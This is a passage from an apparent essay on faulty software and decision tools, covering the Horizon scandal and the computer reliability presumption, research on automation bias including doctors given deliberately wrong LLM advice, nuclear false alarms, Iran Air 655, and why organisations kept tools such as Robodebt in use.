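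In Volume 1, Williams also found that a number of Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew, or at least should have known, that the first version of Horizon could produce errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". "Knew or should have known" covers both people who lied and people who failed to ask, and Williams does not say which employees belong to which group. That is a matter for the inquiry's remaining findings, which do not seem to have been published. The headlines NewsNow had gathered by 1 December 2026 mention no further volume, although they report that police were focusing on 15 suspects. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a dashboard for tracking the inquiry's recommendations, last updated in October.

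In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing most of the convictions by law, without waiting for individual appeals. By then many of those convicted had lived with a criminal record for well over a decade.

### Was the presumption to blame?

There is a good argument that the presumption of reliability had little to do with these convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failure to investigate the shortfalls properly and to disclose what it knew about Horizon. Prosecutors already had a duty to hand over material that might help the defence. If the Post Office had given Misra's lawyers the bug report and the error log, they would have had evidence of faults, and the presumption would no longer have applied.

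Section 69 might not have protected her either. In a 1993 shoplifting case, R v Shephard, the House of Lords held that the prosecution could satisfy the section without calling a computer expert. Testimony from a store detective who was familiar with the tills and said they had been working was enough. Fujitsu could easily have produced a witness like that. Its employees kept using the language of section 69 long after the repeal. Their standard witness statements said that "at all material times the system was operating properly", or else that any fault had not affected the records. Fraser criticised one employee for denying in court that Fujitsu had a standard wording.

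The Capture prosecutions support the same conclusion. Section 69 was in force for most of the years when branches used the program, and its requirement evidently did not stop people from being convicted over the program's figures. But this evidence is weak, because there were few prosecutions, the surviving records are poor, and courts may have relied on confessions or signed accounts instead of printouts.

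But the presumption made it easier for the Post Office to keep quiet about Horizon's faults. Prosecutors could assume that the program worked instead of having to prove it, so they never had to ask its supplier about known faults and then either disclose the answer or lie about it. The presumption also made Horizon harder to challenge, because defendants needed the fault records to cast doubt on it but had trouble getting them without first giving a reason to doubt it. Many pleaded guilty, often to avoid prison, because they could see no way to prove that the computer was wrong.

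Non-disclosure was therefore the more direct cause, and the presumption helped it continue for so long. If that is right, restoring section 69 alone would achieve little. A requirement to prove reliability would have to include handing over the error logs, because otherwise a routine statement from the supplier would satisfy it.

### The attempt to change the law

The government ran its call for evidence from January to April 2025. It asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and what should replace it. The ministry proposed that any reform should cover evidence "generated by software", including evidence from accounting systems like Horizon, programs that detect fraud or plagiarism, and AI. It wanted to exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and data extracted from phones.

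It also put breathalyser readouts in the second group, which is hard to justify in principle, because a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor. The practical reason is that courts handle many driving cases, and under section 69 defence lawyers had exploited small faults. One argument, about a breath-testing machine whose clock was wrong, reached the House of Lords, which decided in 1997 that the clock did not matter because it had not affected the alcohol reading.

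The main objection to changing the burden of proof is that it could impede prosecutors, because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. A minister told the Lords this in 2024, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on technology and the law, quoted the answer in a later debate published by Parallel Parliament. She replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, the law can hardly leave it unexamined. Both points are sound. Proving that every phone, till and camera was working would waste a great deal of time in cases where nobody doubts them, but the number of such cases is no reason to trust computer evidence that is disputed.

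In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of the civil liberties group Liberty, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. The law reform organisation JUSTICE briefed Parliament on the amendment (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). According to the debate on Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases, and that a lone defendant could not inspect a large company's system. She withdrew the amendment after the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, suggested there might be another way to proceed.

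The version Chakrabarti brought back on 10 March was considerably better. It would have abolished the presumption but allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied it was reliable. Most phone records and till receipts would have been allowed on one of the first two grounds. This answers much of the objection about delay, though courts would still have had to decide which challenges were reasonable. The amendment left it to rules of court to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence. Kidron asked how anyone could do that without proper access to the system that produced it.

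Lord Arbuthnot, who had taken up the sub-postmasters' case as an MP, told the same debate (also on Parallel Parliament) that Levitt had written to him about other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot said criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. The comparison is encouraging but loose, since judges in France and Germany take a much larger part in gathering and testing evidence than English judges do.

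Levitt offered a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, instead of to the law itself. After a meeting, Arbuthnot had the impression that she was determined to deal with the problem that way. He accepted that this might be right, but said it left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Chakrabarti said the detail of the rules and of new guidance for prosecutors would be decisive. She withdrew her amendment, and the bill became law without it.

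According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), its members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. They approved a draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft is meant to improve compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One covers business records. The other requires proof that information supplied by a person was accurate if a machine's output depends on it.

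Such a rule would not have addressed the central problem with Horizon, which could produce the wrong total even when a clerk entered everything correctly. The committee probably could not go much further, either. In its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026), it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption of reliability also comes from the common law, so abolishing it would probably take an Act of Parliament or a decision by a senior court.

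The committee made its next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, on 29 June, and most of them took effect on 5 October. They cover arrest warrants, stalking protection orders and the suspension of internet domain names, among other things, but not the reliability of computer evidence.

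## Whether people overrule a tool when they should

Many sub-postmasters could see that Horizon's totals were wrong, but they had no power to reject them. Organisations often try to catch such errors with human review, in which a person checks a tool's output before or after it takes effect. A reviewer who distrusts the tool is less likely to accept a wrong output but more likely to reject a correct one.

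Suppose a tool gets 95 cases in 100 right. A reviewer who corrects 60 percent of its errors but also overturns 5 percent of its correct outputs will fix 3 cases and spoil almost 5, so the review does more harm than good. If the tool got only 80 cases right, the same reviewer would fix 12 and spoil 4. In general, review improves the results only if

(1 − *q*) × *a* > *q* × *b*

- *q* is the share of cases the tool gets right.
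- *a* is the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- *b* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns.

The more accurate a tool is, the more selective people need to be about overruling it. This helps explain Meehl's evidence that experts who overrule a formula often make the decision worse.

### An assistant that was usually right

Psychologists call it a commission error when a person follows a wrong instruction from a tool, and an omission error when a person misses something because the tool gave no warning. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both in 80 students using a simple flight simulator.

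Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. Skitka's report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, gives the average scores used to calculate the table below.

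| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. They also followed 65 percent of the wrong prompts, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have exposed each one. (The students without an aid got no wrong prompts, so they could hardly fail on those six.)

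Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. According to the 1999 paper's abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. On these figures, the aid led to about 13 more correct responses for every 100 events it handled properly and about 52 fewer for every 100 it got wrong. If the students had kept relying on it to the same extent, it would have done more harm than good once it failed on roughly one event in five. This treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake on one of the 12 faulty events were twice as serious as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid.

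The students followed the aid even though they thought it made mistakes. On average they guessed it was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of .66 for commission errors. They reported this feeling after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

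Aviation Today (2000) described another simulation in which trained pilots behaved similarly. A cockpit display showed a false message that an engine was on fire, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check, and in a questionnaire afterwards the pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

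Adding a second person did not help either. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeated the student task with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs, the pairs were just as likely to make each kind of error. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because people who receive a prompt know what to check, but to catch a problem the aid misses they have to keep watching everything.

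Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and explained both errors mainly by attention. When people have several tasks, they give less attention to the one that a reliable machine seems to be handling. In earlier experiments by Parasuraman, people noticed most failures of an automated monitor when watching it was their only job, but missed many when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Some people look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are vulnerable too, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The second conclusion is a little too strong, because training reduced commission errors in the crew experiment, but it fits the results for omissions.

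### Giving up on a tool that works

In other experiments, people trusted a tool too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them based on the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and their results were less likely to choose the model than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

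This can be consistent with the flight simulator results because the choices were different. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to decide in advance whom to rely on, with the errors fresh in their minds. The students in the simulator had to decide event by event, in seconds, while doing something else. A person can easily complain about an unreliable program and then follow its next instruction because checking is a nuisance.

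Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing only small adjustments limits the damage from a bad override, but it also stops people from correcting a large error. An official who could have changed a Robodebt demand by at most 10 percent would still have sent a bill to someone who owed nothing.

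People may also follow a tool selectively, when its advice matches their stereotypes. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023 in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the source was an algorithm or an expert.

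When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they did not find this selective pattern. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had just happened, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the effect may also be less general than the second experiment implied. *‘Just like I thought’* tested Dutch police officers with a mock predictive policing system and found that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Reviewers like these would catch a tool's error only if their own intuition already contradicted it.

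### Judges and risk scores

One test outside the laboratory comes from Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a score for the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit another crime before trial. If the risk was low or moderate, the judge was supposed to release the defendant without requiring money bail, but could do otherwise by giving a reason. Judges had seen the same predictions before the law. The law attached a recommendation to them, and this by itself affected the judges' decisions.

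The law professor Megan Stevenson examined the records in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that releases rose slightly at first, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told The Intercept (2020). The Intercept reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised judges who ignored them.

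It is hard to know how many of the judges' overrides were mistakes. A judge might have known something about a defendant that the score left out, as the family doctor knew about the professor's broken leg. But judges, like admissions offices, see only some of their mistakes. A serious crime by a released defendant usually becomes public, but nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who learned only from the visible mistakes would drift towards jailing more people, whatever the scores showed.

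Some overrides reflect a disagreement about purpose. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges sentencing people for serious crimes in Virginia responded to risk scores by giving longer sentences to people who scored high and shorter ones to people who scored low. But the judges were consistently lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more often. Many people think youth is a reason for mercy, and better predictions would not prove them wrong.

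A judge can also use a score without being persuaded by it. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures from the institutions around them. So how often judges agree with a tool is a poor measure of its influence on them.

### Doctors given wrong advice

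Much of the best recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors wrong advice about cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

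Doctors who received advice without these errors got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the others. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so the gap on those cases was probably nearer 29 percentage points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training about AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not fully protect them. It may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors do worse with advice that is wrong half the time than with none.

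Long experience helps people somewhat to resist a tool's wrong suggestions. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 percent when the suggestion was correct to 19.8 percent when it was wrong, and the most experienced radiologists' fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

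Planting errors is artificial, but it avoids a problem with an AI's own errors, which may fall on cases that are also hard for people. That could explain some of the gap in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, where clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 40 percent of the time when it was wrong.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning did 12.2 percentage points better than those with no AI, and 7.2 points better than those who saw a diagnosis without the reasoning. But the model was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 15 when it didn't. Radiologists who copied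 every answer would have gained 5 points from that one case, so it is unclear how much the reasoning helped anyone catch an error. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made doctors' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Explanations can even make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered skin disease questions on their own before seeing an AI's answer and the sources it cited. They then judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones.

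When the AI was wrong, physicians sometimes abandoned a right answer they had already committed to. When the physician thought that none of the sources supported the AI, 23 of 25 answers stayed correct. When the physician thought at least one did, only 8 of 23 stayed correct. These numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the change of mind, since a plausible wrong answer could both persuade the physician and make its sources look relevant.

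Waiting to show a tool's advice until people have formed their own opinion seems to matter less than one might hope. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, doctors saw the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

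A warning about the particular answer may do more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic light and a score for each recommendation, based on ratings from three different AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial did not measure the effects of the accuracy figure and the traffic light separately. If the traffic light caused the improvement, the doctors benefited from a signal of which outputs to check, which the students in the flight simulator lacked. But such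 a signal will fail when the models that produce it make the same error as the model they are rating.

### False alarms of nuclear war

Officers who watched for missile attacks during the Cold War had minutes to decide whether to believe a computer's warning. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take ten minutes or less.

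On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and at other American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that none had detected a missile, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. The alarm came from test scenario data that had got into the live warning computers.

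On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD had no sign of a launch, and the screens at different command posts did not agree. The computers routinely sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty chip worth less than a dollar was turning some zeros into twos. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

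In both years the sensors were working, and the fault was in the equipment that processed or passed on their data. Officers could therefore bypass that equipment by asking the people at the sensors.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had much less to go on. On the night of 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. This time the sensor itself was at fault, because it had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. Soviet ground radar could provide an independent check only several minutes later, once any real missiles had risen above the horizon. Petrov's staff saw no missiles in the satellite's pictures. Petrov also reasoned that the United States would not begin a war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had been rushed into service. He reported a false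 alarm to his superiors while still unsure, and later put the odds of a real attack at about even.

Most of these details come from interviews that Petrov gave years later. He did not control any missiles, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported the warning as real. The evidence does not support the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war.

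The officers also had good statistical reasons to doubt the warnings. Nuclear attacks are even rarer than benefit fraud, and the warning systems had produced false alarms before but had never detected an actual attack. All three warnings were false, so someone who rejected every warning would have had a perfect record. We therefore can't tell from these episodes whether the officers would have recognised a real attack.

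### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew identified the plane as an F-14 fighter, and crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The ship fired two missiles about seven minutes after the plane took off.

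The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the tapes of the ship's Aegis combat system that the plane had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. Aegis had the right information, but the crew reported the opposite. Fogarty's report attributed this to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which the crew expected an attack and unconsciously fitted the data to that expectation.

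The blame lies partly with the design of the ship's displays. The large screens that the captain, Will Rogers, was watching did not show altitude. In the middle of a gun battle, someone had to read a number on a small display, remember it, and compare it with the next one to find out whether an aircraft was climbing. An indicator beside the aircraft's symbol showing whether it was climbing or descending would have removed that step.

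Letting a person overrule the machine would not have helped the passengers, because the crew of the Vincennes took their own mistake for the system's reading, and nobody thought they were overruling anything. A second reading by someone who did not share their expectations might have helped. One officer on board suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, Captain David Carlson judged from his own ship's data that the aircraft was not a threat, but he did not challenge the Vincennes before it fired.

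### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need evidence that the tool's error has not affected, and they need to look at it. The students in the flight simulator had perfectly accurate gauges and still followed most of the wrong prompts. The NORAD officers did better partly because they had to contact the sensor stations after an alarm, whether or not they suspected an error. A similar rule could require benefits officers to record the pay for each fortnight, and the source of each figure, before approving a debt.

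Checks like that take time. If each one took half an hour, checking the 20,000 letters that Robodebt sent out every week would have taken 10,000 hours, the full-time work of about 270 officers. If an agency assigned ten people to the job, they would have about a minute for each case, which is too short to look for new evidence.

Authority matters because noticing an error doesn't help unless someone acts on it. Petrov's judgement counted because his job was to report whether an alarm was real. Carlson had no comparable role in the decision on the Vincennes. Reviewers who can only comment on a file are closer to Carlson's position, however good their evidence.

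People also need to be able to overrule a tool safely. Anyone who does so and is wrong takes the blame alone, without the excuse of having followed the tool. Petrov was right, but by his own account his superiors still reprimanded him for not keeping his log during the alarm. Safety is not enough, though. Kentucky's judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores, and many of them returned to their old habits. Someone also has to check whether people were right to overrule the tool.

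To find out whether reviewers overrule a tool when they should, an organisation could record each override and the reason for it, compare it later with what happened, and check a random sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the tool. Together, the two checks would give estimates of *a* and *b* in the formula for whether review helps. If real errors are too rare to learn from, the organisation can plant some, as airport security services already do by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags and recording whether the screener notices.

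## Why organisations kept tools that were failing

Some staff at Australia's Department of Human Services doubted Robodebt before it began. In *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Macdonald (2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had reservations in 2014 because nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Jason Ryman, a director, shared them but felt pressure to move the proposal forward quickly. The scheme then ran for more than four years.

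Scholars have offered several explanations of why organisations carry on like this. Each works well for some of the cases and badly for others.

### Numbers as a defence

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and canals. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, according to the summary of Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. In 1936 Congress required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before the project could be authorised, and opponents began to attack the figures.

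*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) describes these attacks. Electricity companies did not want competition from public dams, and argued that the Corps overvalued the dams' electricity by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railways made similar complaints about canals. The companies and railways rarely won, but they forced the Corps to explain its sampling, traffic forecasts and interest rates.

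The Corps's worst fight was with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both agencies wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them depended on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Officials worked towards uniform methods to avoid another one.

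Porter concludes that heavy reliance on rules is a sign of weakness. He calls it "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", because people trust the experts' numbers only if the experts seem to have no say in them. More secure professions keep their discretion. *In Numbers We Trust*, a 1997 review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts how accountants and actuaries in Victorian Britain persuaded the government to rely on their skill instead of setting explicit standards.

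This helps explain why a poor tool can be hard to drop. An official who sets its number aside has to defend their own judgement to people who already distrust it. The National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) advised against using cost-benefit analysis as the only test of a Corps project, partly because this pushed analysts towards precise figures that were not always accurate. The US Army Corps of Engineers (2022) acknowledged that the method had driven its choice of projects since the 1980s and had contributed to undervaluing environmental and social benefits.

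Porter's account also fits New York's fire station closures and the British rail officials who presented a committee's figures as the output of a model. It doesn't fit Crater, because NASA's managers were not using the formula to persuade sceptical outsiders. It fits Robodebt even less well, because officials who want a number to defend their decisions show it to people, whereas Robodebt's planners left the averaging out of the Cabinet proposal.

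Discretion also has dangers. In an interview with Florin in *The Greatest Number*, Porter warned against idealising a welfare system in which a few officials decide who is in need. Those officials may well favour people close to them, and the people they see as different will do worst.

### Warnings that became routine

Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986 because rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. In the archives she found people who had consistently followed NASA's procedures. The official report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers", she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

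Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* how engineers came to discount these warnings. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one with less, so they thought they had solved the problem. They did not expect very unusual incidents to happen again, and they came to see frequent ones as normal operation. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle could fly with the flaw. NASA later treated falling foam in much the same way.

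A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, but that record could not rule out a risk that few people would accept. If every flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.98²⁴, or about 62 percent. Even with a 1 in 25 chance, it would be about 38 percent.

Vaughan adds that an organisation's structure can hide a problem from the people responsible for oversight even when nobody is keeping a secret, which she calls structural secrecy. NASA's internal safety staff got their funding and authority from the agency they were checking, and could not run their own tests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reached similar conclusions, but Vaughan worked on its staff, so its report does not independently confirm her theory.

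Horizon fits this account fairly well. Staff corrected false entries branch by branch for years without finding the cause, so they too had reason to see the errors as routine.

Structural secrecy explains only the start of Robodebt. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports that the royal commission found no evidence that anyone at the Department of Social Services passed its lawyers' 2014 warning to Human Services at the time, and SBS quotes the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, making much the same point. But both departments knew there was a legal problem by February 2015. By then, according to the commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, Human Services officers were telling ministers that the plan would need a change in the law.

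Normalisation also depends on nothing bad seeming to follow from the warning. Robodebt did harm from the beginning, but to people outside the department.

### Harm that never reaches the people in charge

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies describes an "accountability sink" as an arrangement that leaves nobody answerable for a decision. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of an executive who cuts a hotel's cleaning staff. When a guest arrives to find the room not ready, the clerk can offer a voucher but cannot tell the executive what the cut has done. Davies argues that a sink works by preventing the affected person's experience from changing the system. He also proposes a law that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

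Henman's *The computer says 'DEBT'* cites press reports that the department running Robodebt told frontline staff not to intervene even when they suspected that a debt was wrong, and to send people who objected back to the website. The department sometimes held evidence of a person's true income in its own files and did not use it.

Complaints about Horizon had to pass through many more layers. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Post Office Horizon* (2024) describes a "black box" that a global company built and a public corporation bought, with a board, a government department, ministers and Parliament above them. According to Post Office Scandal's *Ed Davey*, the campaigner Alan Bates wrote to Davey about Horizon on the day Davey became the responsible minister in May 2010. In 2013 an outside review and a lawyer's advice raised serious problems. The Post Office Project summarises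 criticism that the Post Office did not urgently pass most of these problems up its own hierarchy.

Davies's idea has a weakness, because almost any failure looks like an accountability sink afterwards. It is most useful as a way to check whether a complaint from someone harmed by the tool could have led anyone to change it. For years, complaints about Robodebt and Horizon mostly could not. At JPMorgan, the losses appeared in the bank's own accounts, so nobody there could ignore them for long.

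Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person near an automated system may take the blame and protect the technology, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, misled by another reading, shut off the pumps that were still cooling the reactor. Headlines blamed human error. The president's commission recognised wider problems, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

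Blaming the operator can keep a bad tool in use, because it seems to explain the failure. The clearest example is Horizon, where the Post Office recorded a software error as a detected crime whenever it treated a false shortfall as theft, so the error counted in Horizon's favour. Elish's idea applies less well to people with real control, such as JPMorgan's traders. Robodebt made recipients responsible for entering the data, although they were not operators in the usual sense. Henman reports that the head of the department tried to blame them for the scheme's problems.

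### Savings, staff and secrecy

The Australian government also had a financial reason to keep Robodebt, because it had counted the scheme's savings in its 2015 budget before anyone had properly evaluated a pilot. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, officials expected A$1.1 billion from reviewing 866,857 mismatched files, or about A$1,270 a file. A mismatch isn't necessarily a debt, but they reasoned that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant hundreds of thousands of debts. Officers had also already reviewed the worst files for each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. The government later extended the scheme to five more years of records, and Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, puts its savings goal at A$4.77 billion. By then, checking each debt properly could have meant losing savings the government had already budgeted for.

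Those savings depended partly on cuts to checking staff, which are also hard to reverse. An organisation with fewer checkers receives fewer reports of mistakes, and can take that as a sign that it needed fewer checkers. NASA had cut its safety staff and handed more oversight to contractors, which Vaughan says weakened the agency's own expertise. New York's fire department had nobody left who could repair the old siting model.

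Secrecy about the software helps explain only some of the cases. In Idaho and in the Horizon cases, outsiders could not find the faults without documents that the state or Fujitsu held. But anyone who understood casual work could see what was wrong with income averaging. The quants whom MacKenzie and Spears interviewed could list the Gaussian copula's flaws, and their banks kept it because other banks used it.

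### How long correction took

The table compares six cases. A warning counts if someone in the organisation, or at its supplier, put the problem on record.

| Tool | First documented internal warning | Stopped or corrected | What forced the change | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crater | January 2003: engineers say they are far outside the tested range | July 2003: impact tests show what the foam could do | The loss of Columbia and the investigation | Seven astronauts |
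| JPMorgan's new VaR model | January 2012: reviewers call the manual process error-prone | May 2012: the bank goes back to the old model | Trading losses and press attention | Shareholders |
| Rail franchise model | Early in the project, date unclear: the team knows it was built for something else | October 2012: the government cancels the competition | A losing bidder's court case | Taxpayers and bidders |
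| England's exam grades | By 13 August 2020: Ofqual's own tests show many grades would be wrong | 17 August 2020 | Public protest | Pupils |
| Robodebt | November 2014: legal advice | November 2019 | Court cases | Benefit recipients |
| Horizon | 2006 or earlier: a Fujitsu engineer describes a bug that has lasted years | December 2019: High Court judgment, four years after the last prosecutions | A group action by sub-postmasters | Sub-postmasters |

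Internal warnings alone did not stop any of these tools. The exam grades were withdrawn four days after pupils saw them, but Robodebt continued for five years after the legal advice, and it took at least thirteen years for a court to rule on Horizon's faults.

Tools were not always corrected faster when they harmed more people. The exam results affected many people and were corrected quickly, but everyone affected had found out on the same morning, when universities were about to fill their places. Robodebt made unlawful demands on hundreds of thousands of people, but they received their letters separately over several years, and many assumed the mistake was their own. The rail competition had only four bidders, but one could afford to sue, and the government gave way seven weeks after announcing the winner.

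A better summary may be that organisations act quickly when the harm affects them too. JPMorgan was losing its own money, and Virgin and the protesting pupils could create trouble for ministers within days. Sub-postmasters waited far longer for attention. The Institute for Government notes that the government sped up their compensation only after the story had "captured the public imagination" in 2024.

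Robodebt continued despite public criticism and a court challenge. The department paused it in January 2017 after bad press, but resumed it in April after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whom a senior official had misled, found that it was operating within the law (dates from the National Anti-Corruption Commission). Madeleine Masterton later challenged her debt in court. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the department received advice in March 2019 that the scheme was probably unlawful, and avoided a ruling by dropping her debt. It kept pursuing other people for months. An agency can keep using a bad tool for a long time if it can settle with each person who challenges it.

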